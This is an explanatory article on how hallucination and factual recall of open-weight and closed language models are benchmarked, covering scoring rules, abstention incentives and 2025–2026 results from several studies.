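These figures are the percentage of questions answered correctly, so false answers and refusals count the same. The Qwen3-32B row compares the same weights with and without reasoning before answering, so it shows the benefit of reasoning, not of training. The large losses in the lower rows may not mean the models forgot facts, because models trained only with reinforcement learning often repeated the same faulty line of thought or gave a final answer that didn't match their reasoning.

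Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, reached the opposite conclusion about DeepSeek-R1, which hallucinated more often than DeepSeek-V3 on TruthfulQA, HaluEval and a similar test, HalluQA. The results are compatible because the tests measure different skills. R1 recalled more answers to trivia questions but was worse at avoiding misconceptions and at judging which of two answers was correct.

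One explanation for false answers is that the reward favors guessing. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Yu and colleagues think several findings support this hypothesis, but say that no one has yet run the decisive experiment, which would train copies of one model with different rewards and keep everything else fixed. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites two studies in which reasoning models were worse than ordinary ones at declining unanswerable questions. OLMo 3 Instruct is a partial counterexample because it declined slightly more biography requests after reinforcement learning than before.

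Li and Ng also argue mathematically that a model that assigns all its probability to a wrong answer never produces the right one, so it never earns a reward and receives no signal to change. This explains how a confident error can survive training, but not why training would create new ones. Their remedy also rewards each reasoning sentence that the evidence supports and penalises each one that it contradicts. In their experiments on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, this reduced hallucinations and improved mathematical reasoning.

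Reinforcement learning can also train recall directly. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), researchers rewarded OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B for correct answers to TriviaQA questions. The share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose by 27.1 points on TriviaQA and 12.2 on Natural Questions, but only 1.5 on the harder SimpleQA. Part of the two larger gains probably came from the model learning the expected wording, since a second measure of recall rose by only 9.9 points on TriviaQA and 4.2 on Natural Questions.

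Reasoning seems to help mainly by making stored facts easier to recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that leading models could recall 10% to 20% of the tested facts only when they reasoned first. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that writing down related facts helps a model retrieve the right answer, but inventing a false one makes a wrong final answer more likely. Favouring chains of reasoning without invented facts improved accuracy.

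## How to set up a fair test of open-weight against closed models

The conditions of a test can decide whether an open-weight or a closed model scores higher. In Becker and colleagues' results for OLMo 3, for example, the later training stages raised or lowered the score depending only on how refusals were treated.

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tests open-weight and closed models under the same conditions with AA-Omniscience, a set of short factual questions. The original set has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed those that were too easy, ambiguous or dependent on one document. Each question has a single short answer,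 such as a name, date or number.

### What the model has to do

The evaluator first decides whether the model must answer from memory or from a supplied document. AA-Omniscience tests memory, since it supplies no documents. Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy rises clearly with size among open-weight models, so a memory test favours large models and underrates small open-weight ones for users who will supply documents anyway. A test that supplies documents, however, hides gaps in what the model knows.

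The meaning of "hallucination" also varies between tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a check for legal work based on case files. One model lists statements that contradict the files, cite content the files don't contain, or have no basis in them. A second model reviews each flagged statement and can clear it. The check doesn't cover citations to case law and statutes, so a model could invent a court ruling and still pass. A low hallucination rate on such a test is weak evidence of how accurately the model would answer from memory.

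The second choice is the length of the answers. Short answers are easier to mark, but they overstate the reliability of models whose precision falls as they write more. If long answers are scored only by precision, models that write little have an advantage.

Web search should be on for both models or off for both. A closed model used through its owner's product may search by itself, while a downloaded open-weight model can't search until someone connects a search tool. Comparing the two in their default setups therefore favours the closed model, and part of its lead comes from the search engine. AA-Omniscience tests all models without tools.

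### How each model runs

Many models let the user choose how much they reason before answering. In December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a net score of 67 at its highest effort setting, and scored 65 and 64 at the next two. An evaluator who runs one model at its highest setting and another at its default gives the first an advantage unrelated to what the models know. A cap on output length can also make the comparison unfair by cutting off a model that reasons at length. Artificial Analysis lets reasoning models write as much as their developers allow and limits other models to 16,384 tokens.

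The prompt should also state whether models may abstain. The AA-Omniscience prompt instructs the model to give only the answer and states that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. If the prompt doesn't mention abstention, how often each model abstains depends on how its developer trained it. Models that guess more then have an advantage on accuracy and a disadvantage on hallucination rate.

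The evaluator should record each model's dated version, its host and any compression. The owner of a closed model can change it without changing its name, so an old score may not describe the current model. A company that hosts an open-weight model may run a compressed copy to save money, which can make the original look worse than it is. A newer model may also have been trained on more recent facts, but this hardly affects scores on the original AA-Omniscience, because fewer than 2% of its questions concern information first published in 2025.

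### Who grades, and who has seen the questions

A grading model may favour answers from its own family. For the original AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed with human graders more closely than GPT-5 and two open-weight models. Grading against a reference answer leaves less room for favouritism than openly judging quality. For some longer tasks, Artificial Analysis uses three judges from different companies instead of one.

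Changing the grader can move scores even when no model has changed. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in August that a new grader changed most models' scores by less than a point on its Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests, but raised one model's score by 2.7 points. That is enough to reverse a close result if the evaluator graded one model before the change and the other after it.

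The wording of the grading rules also affects scores. AA-Omniscience marks "1.5" wrong if the reference answer is software version "1.5.0", and gives "28.1 million" only a partial mark if the reference is 28 million. It counts a reply as an abstention if the reply admits ignorance but names two candidates, one of them right.

The choice of question writer can also bias the result. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that questions written by GPT-5 may suit other GPT-5 models. The questions are in English and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries, which may disadvantage models trained on more Chinese text, including many of the leading open-weight models.

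Public test questions can end up in training data, and a model that has memorised them looks more knowledgeable than it is. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that accuracy on law and ethics questions fell by 19.8 points when the researchers reworded them. It links such drops to memorised test material, which would favour any model trained on it, open or closed.

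Jackson and colleagues therefore published only 10% of their questions. When version 1.1 came out in October 2026, the net scores of 86 models on public and private questions correlated at 0.991 and differed by only 0.2 points on average. That is good evidence against widespread memorisation of the public questions, though individual models may still have memorised some. Private questions are harder to keep private when testing closed models. An evaluator can run an open-weight model on a private computer, but has to send every question to a closed model's owner, who could keep it.

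### Accuracy, hallucination rate and net score

AA-Omniscience sorts the replies into c correct, p partially correct, i incorrect and a abstentions, and calculates three measures:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Jackson and colleagues call the net score the Omniscience Index. It runs from −100 to 100, and zero means the model gave as many wrong answers as right ones. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model didn't get right.

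Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy in December 2026 was 79%. Its net score was 67, so it gave about 79 − 67 = 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. It failed to answer 21 correctly, so its hallucination rate was about 12/21, or 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be from 51% to 63%.

A hypothetical small model with 10% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 8% fails to answer 90 of 100 questions correctly. It gives a wrong answer to 8% of those 90, or about seven.

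| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | Invented small model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79 | 10 |
| Wrong | 12 | 7.2 |
| Partial or declined | 9 | 82.8 |
| Hallucination rate | 57% | 8% |
| Net score | 67 | 2.8 |
| Wrong share of correct and wrong answers | 13% | 42% |

The small model has a far lower hallucination rate and makes fewer errors, but it can answer few of the questions correctly, and a much larger share of the answers it gives are wrong. The two rates also cover different questions, since Claude's comes from the 21 that were hardest for it and the small model's comes from 90 that include many easier ones. An evaluator who reported only the hallucination rate would recommend the small model, and one who reported only accuracy would miss that Claude usually guesses when it lacks the answer. The example is realistic, since the small LFM3-1.7B had one of the lowest hallucination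 rates on the test, at 8%.

The net score combines both kinds of information but doesn't show how a model reached it. A model that declines every question scores zero, as does one that gets half right and half wrong. A model that declined everything would have placed fourth among the 36 that Jackson and colleagues tested, although none came close to declining that often. The researchers suggest that a future version could subtract only half a point for an error, which would raise the half-right model to 25 and leave the one that declines everything at zero.

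Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index gives a 10% weight to accuracy and a 5% weight to how often a model avoids giving a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. A model that declined every question would still get a third of the credit for these two measures. Publishing all four counts avoids this problem because readers can apply whatever penalty suits their use.

Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, after Artificial Analysis removed those that had become too easy to distinguish current models. Most models score lower on it, so an evaluator can't compare one model's old score with another's new score. The change can also affect the three measures differently. Suppose a model gets 79 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong, and the evaluator removes 40 that it got right. Its accuracy falls to 65% and its net score falls from 67 to 45, but its hallucination rate stays at 57%.

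Small gaps between models can also come from the choice of questions. If Artificial Analysis had drawn a different 3,000 questions of the same kind, a net score of 67 could easily have come out about two points higher or lower. Comparing two models question by question on the same set reduces this uncertainty.

### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare language models to students taking an exam that gives no marks for a blank. They imagine a Model A that says when it is unsure and a Model B that is otherwise similar but always guesses. Suppose both know 60 of 100 answers, and B guesses the other 40 and gets four right. B wins on accuracy, 64% to 60%, but if each wrong answer subtracts a point, B scores 28 and A scores 60.

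Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give an admission of ignorance a lower mark than a fair answer with factual errors. Developers use such scores to choose training data and methods and to decide which model to release, so the pressure to guess can affect all of development. Kalai and colleagues doubt that a few extra hallucination tests can outweigh this pressure, and propose changing the main benchmarks instead.

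Their remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and an error costs t/(1 − t), a model whose answer has probability q of being right can expect

score = q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only if q exceeds t. With t = 0.5, the penalty for an error is one point, as in the net score, so a model should answer when it is more likely to be right than wrong. With t = 0.9, the penalty is nine points.

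In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested how much the instructions matter. They gave two closed OpenAI models 4,326 SimpleQA questions, first without mentioning the scoring and then telling them that only correct answers earn credit.

| Percentage of questions | GPT-5-mini, scoring not stated | o4-mini, scoring not stated | GPT-5-mini, told to guess | o4-mini, told to guess |
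|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0 | 20.6 | 21.8 | 20.2 |
| Wrong | 20.8 | 76.8 | 76.7 | 79.3 |
| No answer | 63.2 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 0.4 |

Without the statement, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though it made almost four times as many errors. When the statement made clear that both models should guess, GPT-5-mini had the higher accuracy. The first comparison had measured the models' tendency to guess as well as their knowledge, and a comparison between an open-weight model and a closed one could do the same.

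In a second experiment, four closed models answered each question twice and declined if their two answers disagreed. This lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61% but raised its net score from 43 to 52. The other three models also lost accuracy and gained net score. A developer judged on accuracy would therefore reject the method. When the questions included the scoring rules, the method improved results at every penalty level, including zero. But at zero penalty, the models chose the better of their two answers instead of declining, so that gain came from a different procedure.

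### Objections to the argument

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) attributes models' guessing to preference tuning as well as benchmarks, because human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones. Better benchmarks would not change what raters prefer, though they might give developers a reason to correct for this preference.

Kalai and colleagues trace the first errors to pretraining. They prove, for a simplified case, that if a base model's probabilities match its training text, its error rate will be at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in that text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. They use scoring to explain why later training doesn't remove these errors.

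The evidence for that claim is indirect. The experiments show which models and methods do better under a given score, but not that the score caused developers to train models that guess. GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample, because OpenAI released it even though it was less accurate than o4-mini under ordinary scoring.

Another objection is that no scoring rule can eliminate hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that models can abstain, and gives the example of a program that answers a fixed list of questions, does sums and declines everything else. That program makes no errors, but like the invented small model, it is of little use for most questions.

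The proposed remedy has limits too. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state how sure they want a model to be, so a test that states the penalty is less like ordinary use. The right penalty also varies, since a wrong load limit for a lift does more harm than a wrong acronym. And a scale of correct, wrong and declined has no category for a hedged answer such as "probably 1971". An evaluator can partly address these limits by testing both models with and without a stated penalty.

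### Which models to compare

The evaluator still has to decide which open-weight model to set against which closed one. Suppose a test covers five invented models:

| Model | Net score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight, large | 60 | 3 cents |
| Open-weight, medium | 30 | 1 cent |
| Open-weight, small | −15 | 0.1 cents |
| Closed, large | 65 | 10 cents |
| Closed, medium | 35 | 3 cents |

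The closed models lead by 25 points on average, and the best closed model leads the best open-weight model by 5 points. At three cents per question, the open-weight model leads by 25 points.

A group average shows what to expect from a model picked at random from that group, but few users choose a model that way. The average also depends on which models the evaluator includes. Developers release many small open-weight models, and each one can lower the open-weight average even though the best model is no worse. If the evaluator lists one model at three effort settings, it enters the average three times.

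Comparing the best open-weight model with the best closed model shows how much reliability a user gives up by ruling out closed models on a given date. This comparison suits someone who needs the most reliable answers and can afford any model. It doesn't show how typical models compare, and it favours the group with more entries, because one of them is more likely to score well by luck.

Pairing models by size would show which developers get more factual reliability from the same number of parameters. Evaluators can do this among open-weight models, but the owners of most closed models don't disclose parameter counts. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, noted that the open-weight Qwen 3.8 27B matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on the Intelligence Index. Luna probably has far more than 27 billion parameters, but outsiders can't check. Artificial Analysis therefore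 charts score against size only for open-weight models.

Pairing models by cost is more practical and shows which one answers more reliably for a fixed budget. The evaluator should count the tokens a model uses for reasoning, since a model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it reasons at length. However, cost is a poor substitute for size, because a closed model's price includes whatever margin its owner charges, while an open-weight model's price depends on the host or the user's own hardware.

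## How open-weight and closed models compare in 2025 and 2026

The best closed models of 2025 and 2026 recalled facts more reliably than the best open-weight ones. The size of their lead depends on the models compared and how the test treats refusals. In an audit of scholarly citations, the two groups gave unverifiable references about equally often.

### AA-Omniscience since November 2025

Jackson and colleagues published the first AA-Omniscience results in November 2025. Of the 36 models tested, only Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 had a net score above zero. All three are closed, so every open-weight model tested gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones.

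The following April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) compared three new open-weight models from Chinese companies with three leading closed models. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) added Kimi K3, a much larger model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All scores in the table come from version 1 of the test.

| Model | Weights | Total parameters | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
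| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Closed | Not published | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | Not published | 26 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | Not published | 20 |
| Kimi K3 (July) | Open | 2.8 trillion | 18 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 1 trillion | 6 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | Open | 1 trillion | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 1.6 trillion | −10 |

In April, the closed models had an average net score of 26 and the open-weight models 0, and the best closed model led the best open-weight one by 27 points. On the Intelligence Index, the best open-weight models were 3 to 6 points behind. The net score has twice the range of the Index, but even half the 27-point gap is 13.5 points, so open-weight models lagged further behind on facts than on general ability.

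Kimi K3 narrowed the gap with Gemini 3.1 Pro to 15 points. But by July, Anthropic and OpenAI had released Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored higher than Kimi K3 on the Intelligence Index. The gap between the newest open-weight and closed models may therefore have been larger than the table shows.

Artificial Analysis tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot released its weights. According to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3*, anyone can now download them under a licence that restricts some commercial use. In October, Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further trained version that Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls the company's most capable open-weight model. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the company had promised the weights for 4 November. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, which predates that release, gives the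 model 55 on the Intelligence Index.

A model's score on general tests is a weak guide to its factual reliability. In the first AA-Omniscience results, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than Kimi K2 Thinking, a newer open-weight model that does better on general tests.

Claude Fable 5.2 has the three highest net scores on version 1.1, and no open-weight model scores above 64, the lowest of the three. Two versions of Google's closed Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rates, both 4%, according to Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3's score of 18 comes from version 1, so it can't be compared with Claude's 67.

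### Knowing more or guessing less

A model can lead on net score by giving more correct answers, fewer wrong ones, or both. Artificial Analysis published both accuracy and net score for two Gemini models in March 2026, and the July report on Kimi K3 gives both for two Kimi models. Subtracting net score from accuracy gives the number of wrong answers.

| Version 1, per 100 questions | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Net score | Hallucination rate |
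|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56 | 40 | 4 | 16 | About 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55 | 22 | 23 | 33 | About 49% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 33 | 27 | 40 | 6 | 39% |
| Kimi K3 | 46 | 28 | 26 | 18 | 51% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro leads Kimi K2.6 by 27 points, with 22 more correct answers and five fewer wrong ones. Most of that lead came from recalling more facts. It leads Kimi K3 by 15 points, with nine more correct answers and six fewer wrong ones.

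Kimi K2.6 had a lower hallucination rate than Gemini 3.1 Pro but gave more wrong answers. The rate is also misleading when comparing Kimi K3 with K2.6. On the same 100 questions, K3 would give about one more wrong answer than K2.6 and 13 more correct ones, but its hallucination rate is 51%, up from K2.6's 39%, which Artificial Analysis describes as a regression.

The two Gemini models show the opposite pattern. Their accuracy was almost the same, but the newer model left more questions unanswered and gave about 18 fewer wrong answers, which doubled its net score.

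### A test with longer answers

Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *KGHaluBench*, compared 15 open-weight and ten closed models on longer answers. Their program picks a random entry from Wikidata and asks the model for an overview of about 200 words that includes three particular facts. If the entry were the invented cyclist Tomás Arrieta, the program might ask for his birthplace, his team and his date of birth. It would score the answer out of three:

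- Each requested fact earns one point if the answer states it correctly. A missing fact counts as wrong.
- The whole answer earns nothing if it seems to describe somebody else. To decide this, the program compares its wording and meaning with a reference description.
- A refusal earns one point.

Refusing therefore scores the same as getting one fact out of three right. Because the questions are random, Robertson and colleagues adjust each score for question difficulty and call the result weighted accuracy. Each model answered ten sets of 150 questions.

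The scoring is far from exact. People agreed with the program's decision about the subject of an answer 79% of the time and with its verdicts on single facts 88% of the time. But because the same program scored every model, these errors affect comparisons of group averages less than they affect any single score.

The closed models averaged 55.9%, and the seven open-weight models with at least 235 billion parameters averaged 48.3%. The five best models were all closed, led by GPT-5 with 65.6%. The best open-weight model, GLM-4.5, came sixth with 54.4%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Robertson and colleagues take this as a sign that the gap is narrowing, though one round of tests can't show a trend.

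The difference of about eight points depends heavily on who is in each group:

| Comparison | Closed | Open-weight | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All closed against large open-weight models | 55.9 | 48.3 | 7.6 |
| All closed against all open-weight models | 55.9 | 38.1 | 17.8 |
| Closed without GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, against large open-weight models | 58.6 | 48.3 | 10.3 |
| Only those three closed models against large open-weight models | 49.7 | 48.3 | 1.4 |
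| Best closed against best open-weight model | 65.6 | 54.4 | 11.3 |

The published comparison leaves out small open-weight models but includes the closed developers' smaller, cheaper models, so the closed group looks somewhat weaker than it would in a comparison of flagship models. The large open-weight models performed almost the same as the three cheaper closed models.

The credit for refusals hardly affects the gap between closed and large open-weight models. Without it, the closed average falls to roughly 50% and the large open-weight average to 44%. It affects individual models much more. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49% of the questions, so more than a third of its score came from refusals. Kimi K2 declined fewer than 1%, and without the credit it would overtake GLM-4.5 as the best open-weight model.

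### Parameter count

In Robertson's results, the five open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters averaged 24%, the three with 70 to 120 billion averaged 38%, and the seven larger ones averaged 48%. Among those seven, size made little difference. GLM-4.5 outscored two DeepSeek models about twice its size and Kimi K2, which is about three times its size.

When small models attempted an answer, they described the wrong subject 55% of the time, compared with 12% for the larger closed models. The gap was smaller for errors in the requested facts, at about 52% and 27%. Large models are thus much better at recognising an obscure person or place, but they still get many of the details wrong. About 40% of the stronger models' answers contained exactly one wrong fact, which a reader could easily miss in an otherwise accurate paragraph.

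Two Llama 3.1 models provide cleaner evidence because they are from the same generation and declined similar shares of the questions (31% and 38%). When they answered, the 8B model got about 27% of the requested facts right, and the 405B model got about 65% right.

Size is a poor guide to how often a model guesses. Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B each identified the subject correctly in 39% of their responses. But Gemma declined only 3% of the questions and described the wrong subject in 59% of its responses, while Llama, which declined more often, described the wrong subject in 30%. OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-20b declined 56% of the questions, while the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 declined almost none.

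AA-Omniscience shows the same split. Jackson and colleagues report that Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek R1, two of the largest open-weight models in the first round, were more accurate than the smaller ones. But Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than the larger Kimi K2 models because its hallucination rate was lower, at 51%. In April 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro had 60% more parameters than Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro but scored 14 to 16 points lower. Artificial Analysis attributes the gap to more frequent hallucination.

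A model's net score can also change a great deal while its size stays the same. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Kimi K2.5 a net score of −11 in January 2026 and its successor, K2.6, a score of 6 three months later. Both are mixture-of-experts models with 1 trillion parameters that use 32 billion of them for each token. Artificial Analysis (2026) credits K2.6's score mainly to a low hallucination rate.

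From Kimi K2.6 to K3, the parameter count rose to 2.8 trillion and accuracy rose from 33% to 46%. Larger models tend to recall more, but Moonshot also changed the training, so size may not account for all of the gain.

Models this large lose some of the practical advantages of open weights. Kimi K2.5 takes up about 595 gigabytes even when compressed, and a model with 2.8 times as many parameters would need about 1.7 terabytes at the same precision. Few users could run it on their own hardware. Kimi K3, the open-weight model that came closest to the closed ones on facts, was also no longer a cheap alternative. Using it through Moonshot's service cost $0.94 per Intelligence Index task in July, close to the $1.04 for OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost only $0.04 but gave more wrong answers than right ones on AA-Omniscience.

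### OpenAI's open-weight and closed models

Comparing models from the same company removes some of the differences between developers. Robertson and colleagues tested two open-weight OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and two closed ones, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5. The last two columns, calculated from their published rates, show the share of requested facts that each model got right, first counting refusals as zero and then leaving them out.

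| Model | Weights | Weighted accuracy | Declined | Facts right, all questions | Facts right, answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Open | 29.5% | 55.9% | 11% | 24% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 40.6% | 38.9% | 27% | 45% |
| GPT-5 mini | Closed | 49.6% | 49.7% | 33% | 66% |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 65.6% | 10.1% | 63% | 70% |

Both closed models did better than both open-weight ones on each measure of correctness. GPT-5 mini led gpt-oss-120b by six points when refusals counted as zero, and by 22 points on the questions each model answered. GPT-5 mini declined more often, and some of its advantage on answered questions probably comes from skipping harder ones, as with the cautious models in earlier tests.

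Qwen3-30B's answers contained more correct facts than those of the similarly sized gpt-oss-20b, but gpt-oss-20b had the higher weighted accuracy (29.5% versus 22.2%) because the metric gives credit for refusals. That credit made up nearly two-thirds of gpt-oss-20b's score.

The gap between open-weight and closed models also appears among OpenAI's own models, so differences between companies can't explain all of it. But the comparison doesn't show that OpenAI's closed models are better because they are closed. OpenAI hasn't published their size, and they may be much larger than gpt-oss-120b. It may also have trained them on different data.

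These models are more cautious on some tests than on others. gpt-oss-120b declined 39% of Robertson's questions, but Jackson and colleagues found that it had a high hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience when set to reason at length. Robertson asked for an overview of an unfamiliar subject, and it may be easier for a model to recognise a name it has never seen than a gap in its knowledge of tax law or software. The reasoning settings may also have differed.

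### Citations to papers that may not exist

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, used a different task and got a different result. He asked five open-weight and five closed models for scholarly references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and artificial intelligence. Half of the basic prompts asked for "recent and influential" work and half for "seminal and foundational" work. The models gave 69,557 citations in total.

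A program searched three databases of scholarly publications for each citation and scored the match from 0 to 100. The title counted for 60% of the score, and the authors and year for 20% each. Naser counts any citation scoring below 80 as hallucinated, so his hallucination rate is the share of citations without a close match. The rate excludes refusals.

| Model | Weights | Citations | No match at 80 | No match at 65 |
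|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Closed | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5 nano | Closed | 3,293 | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Open | 8,471 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open | 8,105 | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | Closed | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 6,802 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | Open | 7,976 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Closed | 7,745 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
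| Llama 4 Scout | Open | 8,952 | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

Naser reports a rate of 41.3% for the open-weight models and 42.3% for the closed ones, and concludes that citation accuracy is almost unrelated to whether a model's weights are open. Those figures pool all the citations in each group, so models that give more citations count for more. The two GPT-5 models had the lowest rates but gave fewer than half as many citations as most of the others. If every model counts equally, the closed average falls to 37.1%, while the open-weight average barely changes, to 41.5%.

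The result also depends on how close a match has to be. With a match threshold of 65 instead of 80, open-weight and closed models both average about 17%, with each model weighted equally. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, then replaces Claude Haiku 4.5 as the worst model, while GPT-5 mini stays in first place.

The looser rule is probably more accurate about whether a paper exists. Naser had GPT-4.1 mini search the web for 75 citations that scored between 65 and 79, and it found that 71 were real. By his count, 58% of the citations below 80 fall in this range, so more than half of the citations counted as invented are probably real papers with mistakes in the title, authors or year. The stricter rule is still useful to a reader who needs a reference that is correct as written.

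GPT-5 mini had a low failure rate, but it also gave fewer references. Under the stricter rule, 3,149 of its citations passed and 406 failed, compared with 6,023 and 2,448 for DeepSeek V3.1. GPT-5 mini may also have chosen safer papers to cite, since the typical paper it cited correctly had been cited over 1,000 times, compared with 668 for DeepSeek.

### Why the results disagree

The three tests measure different behaviour. The AA-Omniscience prompt encourages models to abstain when unsure. Robertson and colleagues reward a refusal but don't mention the reward in the question. Naser asks models for references and scores only the ones they give.

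Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked very differently in two studies. In Jackson's first results, it had one of the lowest hallucination rates, 26%, although it answered only 16% of the questions correctly. It avoided many errors by declining to answer. When Naser asked it for references, it had the highest rate of unmatched citations under the strict rule. Either study alone would give a misleading impression of how prone the model is to invention.

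Robertson and Naser also tested only one model in common, GPT-5 mini. Robertson's closed group includes flagship models such as GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Naser's closed group consists of smaller, cheaper models from OpenAI and Anthropic, while his open-weight group includes two very large models, DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2.5.

This difference in pairing may explain most of the disagreement. Of the closed models Robertson tested, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash are the most similar to those Naser tested, and their average was within 1.4 points of the large open-weight models' average. So on both tests, smaller closed models were nearly equal to a group that included large open-weight models. Naser notes that a different selection of models might have produced a different result, but he sees the imbalance differently, because he considers the two GPT-5 models stronger than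 any model in his open-weight group.

Each average covers only five models, so replacing one can change it substantially. For example, replacing Claude Haiku 4.5 with a model as accurate as GPT-5 mini would lower the closed-model average by nine points.

### Explanations for the gap

Publishing a model's weights doesn't change its answers. Kimi K3 got its score of 18 before Moonshot released the weights, and anyone who runs the released model without compressing it further should get about the same result. The gap must come from other differences between open-weight and closed models.

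The evidence is most direct for model size, because several comparisons hold the model family fixed. Besides the two Llama 3.1 models, Naser tested two versions of Llama 4. The larger, Maverick, had an unmatched-citation rate of 33.5%, compared with 49.4% for Scout. GPT-5 mini also did better than the smaller GPT-5 nano.

Size improves recall in these comparisons, but most closed developers keep their parameter counts secret, so it is unclear how much of the closed models' lead comes from size. Grok 4 is an exception. Jackson and colleagues cite Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the model, as saying that it has 3 trillion parameters. Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy in the first AA-Omniscience results, at 39%. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that is nearly as large, reached 46% on the same version eight months later. An open-weight model of similar size could therefore pass a leading closed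 one, though only after a delay in which developers had also improved their training.

Pretraining data probably matters as well. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B are almost the same size, have the same knowledge cut-off of December 2023, and rarely declined Robertson's questions. When they answered, Llama got about 50% of the requested facts right and Qwen got 23%. Pretraining data is the most likely cause of the difference, but the models were also fine-tuned differently, and nobody has separated the two effects.

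Naser's results also suggest that open-weight and closed models alike are more reliable on subjects with more training text. Citations went unmatched 27% of the time in artificial intelligence, where many papers are freely available, and 50% of the time in structural engineering, where more papers are behind subscriptions. Every model also did worse when asked for recent work than for foundational work. These results don't show that closed developers have better data, because those developers don't publish it.

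Language could also play a part, since the ten open-weight models that scored highest on the Intelligence Index in April 2026 all came from Chinese companies, but the results don't support it as the main explanation. The five large Chinese models in Robertson's test averaged 49.5%, compared with 45.3% for the two large American open-weight models. In Naser's audit, the two Chinese models had a lower rate of unmatched citations (37%) than the seven American models (42%). Both comparisons rest on very few models.

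Some developers may do more to train their models to abstain. The two Gemini models and the two Kimi K2 models are good evidence that changing how often a model abstains can move its net score by about 17 points without making the model larger. These comparisons don't show which training step caused the change, because Google and Moonshot didn't release copies that differ in only one respect.

Abstention explains less of the gap between open-weight and closed models than of the differences within each group. Both groups range from very cautious models to hardly cautious ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro led Kimi K2.6 mainly because it answered more questions correctly. In Robertson's test, the large open-weight models declined 13% of the questions on average and the closed ones 17%, and most of the gap in scores remained when refusals earned no credit.

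Access to search can't explain the AA-Omniscience gap, because models take the test without tools. Naser also chose models that could answer without retrieving documents. In everyday use, search could widen the gap or reverse it, depending on which model has the better search tool. With search, an open-weight model that recalls few facts but reports its sources accurately might be more reliable than a closed model answering from memory. None of these three tests measures that, because models answer all three without being given documents.
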